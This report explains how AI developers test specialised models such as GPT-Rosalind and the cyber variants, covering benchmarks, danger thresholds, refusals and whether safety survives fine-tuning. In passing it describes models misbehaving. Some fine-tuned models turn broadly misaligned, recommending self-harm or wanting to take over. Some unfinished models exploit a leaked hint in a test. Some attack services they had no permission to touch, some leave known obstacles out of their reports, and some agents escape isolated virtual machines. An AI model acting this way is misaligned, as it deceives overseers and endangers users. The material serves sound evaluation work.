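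In cybersecurity, grading can be more objective because an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or fails. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported results on two tests of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards it applies to the released product. Those safeguards block some requests, so ordinary users will get less capability than the scores indicate.

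That difference matters for models whose main change is fewer refusals, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. In a test without safeguards, such a model and its base would perform about the same, even if a security team found the specialised version far more useful. To measure the benefit, a developer could give both versions the same legitimate security requests, with all the normal filters on, and count how many each completes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber.

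Counts have a standard error too. In Google's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 issues and its base model found 47. If the models found flaws independently and at random, a count of about 50 would typically vary by about 7 from one run to the next, and the difference between two such counts by about 10, so a lead of 8 could be due to chance. The assumption is rough because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Repeating the search several times with each model would show more reliably whether the specialised model finds more.

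Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights but different limits, so a benchmark comparing them could measure only the effect of those limits.

### Why developers write their own tests

Readers may distrust a score when the company reporting it also wrote the test and ran it on its own model. Public benchmarks also have problems, some of which affect specialised models in particular.

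Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. OpenAI said it added two new tests to Astra's cyber evaluation because the model might have read about older software flaws. One is an internal version of ExploitBench labelled June–August 2026. OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, so flaws that became public in those months should be new to it. Labwork Bench and the Dyno test avoid contamination by using data that were never public.

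Public tests also become too easy. Once a model scores 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test cannot measure further improvement, and the developer has to find or write a harder test for the next model.

The strongest argument for OpenAI's own tests is that many public ones have little to do with professional work. Biologists rarely need to answer multiple-choice questions, and are more likely to have to make a decision to a deadline using a blurry image and conflicting results. OpenAI designed LifeSciBench around tasks like this after asking scientists what they do most often. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, makes a similar case for BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw experimental data. Existing benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what an instrument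 normally produces.

These arguments justify writing new tests, but a lab's own test can still have the same flaws as the old ones. OpenAI's MedChemBench takes its problems from published papers and patents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have seen them before. It also says the results do not establish that models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions.

OpenAI says it uses LifeSciBench to align its progress with researchers' needs. This is sensible, but a team that works towards one test for months tends to improve faster on that test than on the work it represents, even if no test question enters the training data. This effect could account for some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 in pass rate. Scores on a test that OpenAI did not use during development would help to show how much.

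Outsiders may eventually be able to run some of these tests. Jiao told Buntz in June that OpenAI would put parts of LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench on independent leaderboards that all the leading labs could use. She did not include Labwork Bench, whose value as a test depends on its data staying private.

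## What safety tests does a specialised model get before release?

Before releasing a model, AI developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's systems. These evaluations draw on many of the same skills as the tests of useful work, because a model that can explain why a drug experiment failed may also be able to explain why a much more dangerous experiment failed. A high score on these evaluations is a reason for the developer to take more precautions.

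### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI rates these dangers under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

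OpenAI looks for the steps where an attacker would probably get stuck and tests models on related skills, because it cannot ask novices to build weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three scenarios for the High level, each with a different pathogen and attacker. OpenAI believes that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing experiments and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore tests whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and uses the score of a good human expert as the threshold. For the Critical level, the obstacles include designing a new pathogen, so OpenAI tests skills related to biological design.

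OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" and gives no formula in the card for combining results into one rating. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and said that further studies of how much AI helps people in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

The rating determines which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews them, and the company's leadership decides whether they are sufficient for release. A model can therefore go on sale with a High or even a Critical rating. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the group approved a plan that relied mainly on restricting who could use the model. A Critical rating applies before release, so Astra needed safeguards even for use inside OpenAI.

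Other developers have similar schemes. Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection, and Google sets earlier alert thresholds so that it has time to respond. Each company chooses its own tests and its own definition of significant help, so one company's ratings can't be converted into another's.

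### The six biology tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI ran six biological tests on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it had trained further on life-science data. Four of them concern laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). The question writers inserted a serious error into each protocol and described the result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but OpenAI removed the options to make the test harder and more realistic.

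TroubleshootingBench covers procedures that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a subtle mistake, such as a poor way of breaking up a tissue sample, and describing the failed outcome.

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the biorisk knowledge test and have not published it. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover all five stages of making a biological threat and concern details that a person would normally learn only from specialists or by trying the work.

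SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, supplied the virology test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by several statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

The remaining two tests concern biological design. In the protein-binding test, the model receives five similar proteins that software has designed to attach to the same spot on a target. Only one of them does, but the model is not told how many to expect. Existing design software rates all five as promising, so its ratings are not enough to identify the right one.

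In the DNA test, the model starts with a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters and changes it so that a particular protein will bind strongly to it. Prediction software scores the result, and the model wins if its design scores higher than one from Ledidi, a freely available design program.

The table shows the results. In the June card, OpenAI gave thresholds only for the two design tests. The other thresholds and the sizes of the biorisk and virology tests come from the September Astra card.

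| Test | Size | Origin of the threshold | Threshold | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
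| Protein binding | 492 sites on 43 proteins | OpenAI's proposal | 50% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| DNA design | 550 tasks | Win rate against Ledidi | 80% | 13.6% | 13.8% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored above the threshold on three of the four laboratory tests and far below it on both design tests. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical, the same rating as its base model.

OpenAI says that the specialised model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. Its tables also show slightly lower scores on ProtocolQA and DNA design, but each gap is about one question or task, so it is reasonable to call them ties. The clearest increase was 9.2 percentage points on TroubleshootingBench. That is about one and a half standard errors on a 156-question test, so it is suggestive evidence that the biology training improved a skill relevant to both misuse and research.

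Some of the human scores behind the thresholds are quite uncertain. The 80th percentile of twelve people is roughly the score of the third best, and a different twelve scientists might have produced a noticeably different threshold. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 passed the TroubleshootingBench threshold by 17 points, so the uncertainty probably did not affect the outcome.

OpenAI justified the 50% threshold for protein binding on the grounds that errors accumulate over a project. A ten-step project in which each step works half the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10). At 90% per step, it would succeed about 35% of the time. A model with a low success rate at one step may therefore be of little use to an attacker. But the argument is weaker if the attacker can easily repeat a failed step.

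### Refusals can hide ability

On these tests, a model that refuses a dangerous question gets no credit, even if it knows the answer. Better refusal training therefore makes the model's knowledge appear less dangerous.

On the biorisk knowledge test, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%. GPT-Rosalind-6, which reportedly has the same weights, refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores are below the 80% threshold.

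OpenAI therefore also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts all refusals and "safe completions" as successes. On this test, a safe completion is a cautious reply that does not fully answer the question. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. Infobae reports an adjusted score of 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6, and OpenAI gives 90.0% for Astra.

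The test has 60 questions, so the 80% threshold is 48 correct answers. The adjustment raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 47 to 51 and Astra's from 38 to 54. With so few questions, a score near the threshold has a standard error of about three questions, so passing or failing by a few questions means little on its own.

GPT-Rosalind-6's result also helps to narrow down how many questions Astra can answer correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6 got nine questions wrong even after the adjustment, while Astra's adjusted score allows for only six wrong answers. If the two models have the same weights, the adjustment has probably credited Astra with a few questions it can't answer correctly. Their shared knowledge is more likely to account for between 47 and 51 correct answers than 54.

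Adding the refusal rate to the original score does not give the adjusted score (78.3% plus 9.4% is 87.7%), probably because the score counts only the most frequent of the 32 answers to each question. The refusal rate presumably counts individual attempts, since 9.4% of 60 questions is 5.6, which is not a whole number. A model that refuses a question five times and answers it correctly 27 times already gets credit for that question, so those refusals need no adjustment.

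SecureBio corrects for refusals by leaving refused questions out of its calculation. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 70 right. Its uncorrected score is 56%, SecureBio's method gives 80%, and OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as correct, gives 86%. SecureBio's figure is a better estimate if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those questions may be harder. OpenAI's method is more cautious, which makes sense when overlooking a dangerous ability would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards.

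A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer without the usual refusals. OpenAI does this for its Critical tests in biology.

The effect of refusals can be even larger in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of security requests, compared with 1.5% for standard GPT-5.6 with its guardrails on. Testing the standard version with its guardrails on would therefore reveal almost nothing about what the specialised version could do.

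### Tests for the Critical level

OpenAI has since retired both design tests it used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It reported their results for the last time in the Astra card and explained what was wrong with the tests.

The protein-binding test accidentally revealed part of its answer. A setting in the test software had a name that included "single_true", from which some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one of the five proteins would bind. With that information, a random guess is right 20% of the time. In June, OpenAI labelled its results pass@4, which normally means that at least one of four attempts is correct. Four independent random guesses would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4), enough to pass the 50% threshold without any knowledge of proteins. Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak does not seem to have helped the released model.

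The DNA test used software to predict how strongly a protein would bind, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that it would become harder to tell whether a model was improving at biology or just learning to reproduce the software's mistakes.

OpenAI ran four biological design tests on both Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. One is an older test from Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model studies 5,000 variants of the outer shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and predicts how well another 1,100 will assemble. The other three are new. In the first, the model predicts how small changes affect the human protein SHP2. In the second, it predicts which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter. The test uses measurements that academic researchers had already made with non-replicating versions of the viruses. In the third, the model predicts how a virus that infects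 bacteria will evolve over 30 days.

OpenAI uses these tasks as proxies, assuming that a model that could design a new pathogen would also be good at them. The tasks are not dangerous in themselves. Astra's results are below, along with those for its helpful-only version where OpenAI reports them.

| Test | Measure | Threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV assembly | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
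| SHP2 function | R² (fit to the measured values) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution | Prediction error, lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed none of the thresholds. It came closest on AAV, but did no better there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529). A simple method using an open protein model scores 0.288 on AAV. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts for the three new tests.

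### Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI relies less on numerical thresholds when deciding whether a model is Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal.

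OpenAI's experts tested Astra by giving it a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with the source code for both and ordinary research tools. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the kernel and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

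Astra's two successes are strong evidence for a Critical rating, though they do not establish how many other systems it could break into. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on the fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's plan to give a group of testers first access to the model's most advanced security abilities. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same Critical rating in cybersecurity, although OpenAI sells it for biology.

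### Mistakes in ordinary professional work

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, such as help with making weapons. Most users of a specialised model will never ask about weapons and are more likely to be harmed by a wrong dose, a misread contract or a citation to a paper that does not exist. Developers need other tests for these mistakes.

Medicine has the most developed safety tests. OpenAI tests its general models on HealthBench Professional, the rubric-graded successor to HealthBench. Longer answers can score higher because they mention more things, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduces its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. But an average score does not distinguish an answer that omits a minor detail from one that could injure a patient.

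OpenAI tests for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. In another test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken. OpenAI counts how often the model fails to report that the tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. This test is relevant to invented citations because a model that cannot search may make up the sources it was asked to find.

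These results are all for general models. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card reports no tests for factual errors, overconfidence or invented citations, even though scientists may rely on the model to summarise research. Some of these errors would lower a model's LifeSciBench score, but the overall score does not distinguish "I don't know" from a confident wrong answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI makes the customer partly responsible. Infobae reports that a qualified person must review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or important decisions.

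Google likewise leaves final validation of MedGemma to its users. The law and finance benchmark results from Google and Anthropic mentioned earlier are also for general models and mainly measure ability. A simple test of overconfidence would be to have a model rate its confidence in each answer as a percentage. In a large group of answers rated 90%, about 90% should be correct.

### What the companies published at each launch

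OpenAI gave much less information about GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.4-Cyber than about its later specialised models, and neither announcement names a system card. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI did not disclose detailed error analyses for that model. For GPT-5.4-Cyber, readers could consult OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), but it covers the general model, which it describes as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

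| Release | Published safety evidence | Separate results for the specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Launch post with research benchmarks and access conditions | No system card named |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Launch post; system card for general GPT-5.4 | No system card named |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Launch post with examples of its behaviour | No system card named |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Own system card | Six biology tests, compared with GPT-5.5 |
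| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Completion rates and an exploit test, reported by Help Net Security | Yes, compared with general GPT-5.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | System card shared with Fable 5.1 | One document for both configurations |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash | The card does not mention the Cyber version |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Own addendum to a system card | Four biology tests for High and four for Critical |

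It is reasonable for Mythos 5.1 to share a system card with Fable 5.1, because they have the same weights and a test of underlying ability would apply to both. The lack of a separate card is more serious for GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. A buyer or regulator would want to know how often these models still refuse clearly malicious requests, which can't be inferred from the general model's refusal rate.

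### Developers set their own thresholds

A developer chooses which danger to test for, writes or selects the test, sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and it earns money if the model goes on sale. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, objects that "each company measures with its own ruler". In the same week of September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity while Anthropic's Mythos, by the post's account a comparably powerful model, stayed in a lower category of Anthropic's framework. Either the models differ in ways the shared benchmarks miss, or the companies set their thresholds at different levels. The post adds that a Critical rating can also advertise a model, so a company's incentives do not always favour a lower rating.

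OpenAI's biology thresholds have also changed. In its June card, it gave 50% for protein binding and 80% for DNA design. In its September card, it said that it had used 30% and 90% "in the past", following a survey of 20 independent experts. One change made the threshold easier to reach and the other made it harder, so there is no sign that OpenAI was adjusting them to get lower ratings. Every reported score was far below all four figures, but a score of 40% on protein binding would have been below the June threshold and above the September one.

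OpenAI says it does not rely only on its own judgment. It gives human experts the same questions as its models, surveys outside specialists, gives some outside organisations access before release, and counts refusals against itself. It also published the flaws in its retired tests, which a company concerned only with looking good would probably have withheld. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical outside review, largely accepts the Critical cyber rating but finds several of OpenAI's other safety claims unjustified.

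These measures make the ratings more credible, but the developer still makes the final decision. OpenAI could reduce the remaining doubt by publishing each threshold before it tests a new model, and by scoring the model against both the old and new thresholds whenever it changes one.

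## Do safety results from the general model still hold after specialisation?

OpenAI published new biology test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but almost none in any other field. It had already tested the base model, GPT-5.5, and argued that those results still applied. That argument is sound only if training a model on one subject leaves its behaviour on other subjects roughly unchanged.

### What OpenAI's argument assumes

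In the system card, OpenAI gives no results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5's capabilities outside biology. Its stated reasons are that these capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and that the model "receives the same model-level safety training". For AI self-improvement (the ability to advance AI research), OpenAI relies on its assessment of GPT-5.5, which had not reached the High threshold. It justifies this by saying that the added data were about biology. In effect, OpenAI is arguing that the general model's results still hold for the specialised model wherever the new training did not aim to change anything.

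OpenAI says only that it has not provided the other results, so it may have run more tests than it published. The table lists the argument's premises and the support OpenAI gives for each.

| Premise | Support in the system card |
|---|---|
| Cyber abilities are no greater than GPT-5.5's | Measured: OpenAI found them "at or below" GPT-5.5's level, but gives no scores |
| Other abilities outside biology are comparable | Stated without results |
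| The model receives the same safety training | Stated, without the order or amount of training |
| That training produces the same refusals despite the added biology training | Assumed |
| Biology data do not improve AI research skills | Assumed from the content of the data |

It seems reasonable to assume that specialising in biology did not make the model much better at AI research, because laboratory protocols and protein data are unlikely to teach it much about building AI systems. The assumption that it still refuses harmful requests outside biology is weaker, because OpenAI deliberately loosened its refusals within biology. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for malware or stolen passwords, but reports no refusal rates for them.

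The order of training also matters. Repeating the safety training after the biology training, or mixing the two, could have restored any refusals the model had lost. If the biology training came last, no later training would have corrected that loss. OpenAI's description is consistent with either order.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training by accident. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises experiments in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models that already refused harmful requests. A few examples designed to break the refusals were enough to compromise them. Safety also declined after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions and answers not designed to cause harm.

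One explanation for why models lose refusals after fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model's earlier behaviour depends on, and if the new data contain no harmful requests, the training does not penalise the model for failing to refuse them.

Qi and colleagues later found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which may explain why refusals are so easy to lose. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't help with that" and giving instructions after "Here are the steps". Training a model to answer more biology questions involves many examples in which the answer starts helpfully, and thousands of these could shift the few opening words on which a refusal depends.

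The size of the effect is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in a model's safety results after seemingly trivial changes to how it was fine-tuned. A developer that fine-tunes a model once and tests it once may therefore get an unusually good or bad result by chance. The researchers, from the National Research Council Canada, think most well-intentioned developers are unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe.

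### Models specialised for medicine and finance

Studies of medical models show that the problem also occurs in real specialised models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested medical safety in Japanese, using three-turn conversations in which the user tries to get a harmful answer. It compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they were built from. On a safety score where higher is better, II-Medical-8B scored 4.50 and its base model 5.60, while II-Medical-32B-Preview scored 4.85 and its base model 6.40.

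The loss was larger in the larger model (1.55 points against 1.10), which is some, though not strong, evidence that the problem does not disappear as models get larger. There are only two pairs, and Fraser and colleagues found that a single fine-tuning run can be unrepresentative.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general counterparts as controllers for a care robot. Medical training brought no significant safety benefit overall, but its effect varied by model. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, Google's medical family, the effect depended on model size.

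The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on clinical questions rewards a model for doing what the user asks, which may make it refuse less often. They take UltraMedical as a sign that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design it to do so.

A financial model gives a more encouraging result, though for a different kind of task. FinGuard is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to detect conversations that break financial rules. The paper *FinGuard* (2026) tests whether the model became worse at recognising other unsafe content, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Averaged over eight general safety benchmarks, FinGuard scored 81.00 on users' requests, against 79.18 for its base model, and 82.37 on models' answers, against 79.60.

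FinGuard therefore kept its ability to recognise harmful text. But a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, so this result doesn't show that a financial assistant with similar training would still refuse harmful requests. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* lists finance, biomedicine and law among the fields where researchers have seen safety decline after specialisation.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

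A model with weakened refusals is more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a different problem, in which a model behaves badly even when the request is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In later experiments, the harmful behaviour included recommending self-harm and expressing a desire to take over the world.

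*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to professional advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and science. Each question had three generated answers: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any field caused broad misbehaviour, and more of it than the insecure code had. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

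That last result matters for specialised models because mistakes in expert data are likely to be subtle. A reviewer would notice a wildly wrong drug dose but might miss a plausible error in a protocol. However, every answer in these experimental datasets was wrong, and a developer's data should be mostly right.

Training on accurate data seems much safer. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless versions of the same datasets did not cause comparable misalignment, so extra training alone is not the cause. This is probably the best reason to think that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not have this misalignment, but it depends on the quality of OpenAI's biology data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

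OpenAI describes its training as incremental, but even a small change to the weights can cause emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears even when developers add only a single "rank-1 adapter". An adapter adds a correction to the original weights without changing them, and rank 1 is the simplest kind. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 correction multiplies each number in one list of 4,096 by each number in another, so training sets only 8,192 numbers to adjust nearly 17 million weights.

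Researchers still disagree about why training on such narrow data has such broad effects. One hypothesis is that a model trained on bad advice learns to play a malicious character more readily than it learns to be wrong about one subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) proposes that training a model to contradict its own beliefs can make it misaligned. Until researchers settle the question, a developer cannot reliably predict from a dataset's subject which other behaviours will change.

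### Do these experiments describe what a large developer does?

A company like OpenAI could object that it would never fine-tune a model on 6,000 wrong answers and release the result. It can mix ordinary conversations and safety examples into the specialised data, then retest the model. The public experiments also mostly use models that are probably much smaller than its products.

There is good evidence that mixing in other data reduces emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, on each of three kinds of harmful advice: risky investments, dangerous sports and bad medicine. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Of the six resulting models, only the Qwen3-8B model trained on financial advice showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18% (plus or minus 8 points). Both models trained on bad medical advice showed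 almost none.

Mixing may hide some of the problem as well as reduce it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 experiment on models that misbehave only when certain words or contexts appear. Diluting the harmful data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards both made the models look safe on general tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

A developer therefore needs to include prompts that resemble the specialised data when it retests the model. For a biology model, these could be harmful requests about fraud or hacking set inside a laboratory report or a discussion of genetic data. Rerunning only the general model's safety questions might miss the problem.

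The design of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* would suit such a test. Its benchmark tests each fine-tuned model for eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares it with its base model and with a model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same type. Without the base model's results, a tester might blame the fine-tuning for a fault that was already there. The benchmark covers several kinds of misbehaviour because different training data tends to produce different kinds. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

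Developers may also be able to screen data before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a way to find directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as "evil". The further fine-tuning moves a model along one of these directions, the more strongly it tends to show the trait, so a developer could flag datasets likely to move it in that direction.

OpenAI retests some of its specialised models. It launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with further security training, on 5 November, with its own system card. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a test of whether the model attacks a service it has no permission to touch. GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in all runs with them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, left it alone in 94.49%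 of runs without the instructions, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so the failure rate without them fell from about 1 in 18 runs to about 1 in 1,400.

This is a relevant test of a specialised model's behaviour, and the result is good. But the test does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because neither report gives a figure for Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber came from.

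Retesting matters because safety can also decline during a leading company's own training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two updated general models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", which made it easier for users to trick the models into answering harmful requests. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These updates may have involved much more training than a typical specialised model gets, but they show that safety can get worse between versions even when a company tries to preserve it, and that tests can reveal this before customers do.

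The experiments show that using the same safety training is not enough to establish that the resulting model is equally safe. They do not establish that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is less safe than GPT-5.5 outside biology, because OpenAI had better data, more experience and the means to repair any damage.

### When the developer has changed the weights

If a developer has trained a model further, the base model's results are only indirect evidence about the new one. Further training is unlikely to greatly improve an unrelated ability, so a quick check may be enough to confirm that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. But it can change refusals and honesty without anyone intending it, so the developer should measure those again.

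These tests need to be large enough to detect a small decline in safety. Suppose the base model complied with 1% of harmful requests and the specialised model with 3%. With 200 requests per model, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests per model, it would be about 4.5 standard errors. Running a few thousand requests through two models is cheap compared with training one of them, so cost is not a strong reason to skip the comparison.

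A specialised model's abilities in its subject need new tests even when the developer mainly wanted to remove refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. The extra training must therefore have improved the model's skill as well as reduced its refusals, and Astra's results would have understated what GPT-6 Cyber can do.

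An inherited danger rating is less of a concern when it is high. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI made a biology model from it and kept the rating, the worst outcome would probably be some unnecessary precautions. Inheriting a rating below High is riskier, because the developer might leave out safeguards that the new model needs.

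Like developers, customers who change an open model can no longer rely fully on its earlier safety results. This applies, for example, to a hospital that fine-tunes Google's MedGemma on its own records. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch for such models that requires no further training. The evaluation covered models from two families, with about 1 to 2 billion weights, so a hospital may need more evidence before using the patch on a larger model.

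### When the weights stay the same

If GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae reports, results about Astra's underlying abilities should apply to it directly. The same is true of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

Results that depend on refusals or filters do not carry over in the same way, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. ETV Bharat reports that in the RemoteExploitBench test, Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, an access level in OpenAI's security programme, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. The two models have different weights, but Astra's score of zero would be an equally poor guide to what a version with the same weights and looser limits could do.

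Good safety results can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult harmful requests. GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses fewer risky biology questions than Astra, so readers cannot assume that this finding applies to it too. The finding may still hold for requests about fraud or violence if OpenAI's changes affect only biology.

Which safety results a developer can reuse for a specialised model depends on how the general model was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests that the non-profit ran after OpenAI switched off the filters outside the model, so the results would also apply to a version of Sol sold without those filters. They might understate what a version that refused less could do, because switching off the filters does not remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

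Even a change in the standing instructions can affect behaviour. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permissions slightly more often when OpenAI added safety instructions. Other instructions could make a model less careful, so the developer should test each version with the instructions that customers will get.

Google does not say whether Gemini 3.8 Flash and its Cyber variant have the same weights, so outsiders cannot tell which results in the Flash model card also apply to the Cyber variant.

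### When the developer adds tools

Products such as Claude Science connect an existing model to databases, programs and other models. The model's test results still apply to the model itself, but they may understate what the whole product can do. Web search alone slightly raised Astra's score on the outside biology test that OpenAI later corrected.

In controlled security tests at OpenAI, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several software flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. Testing each model on its own might not have revealed this ability.

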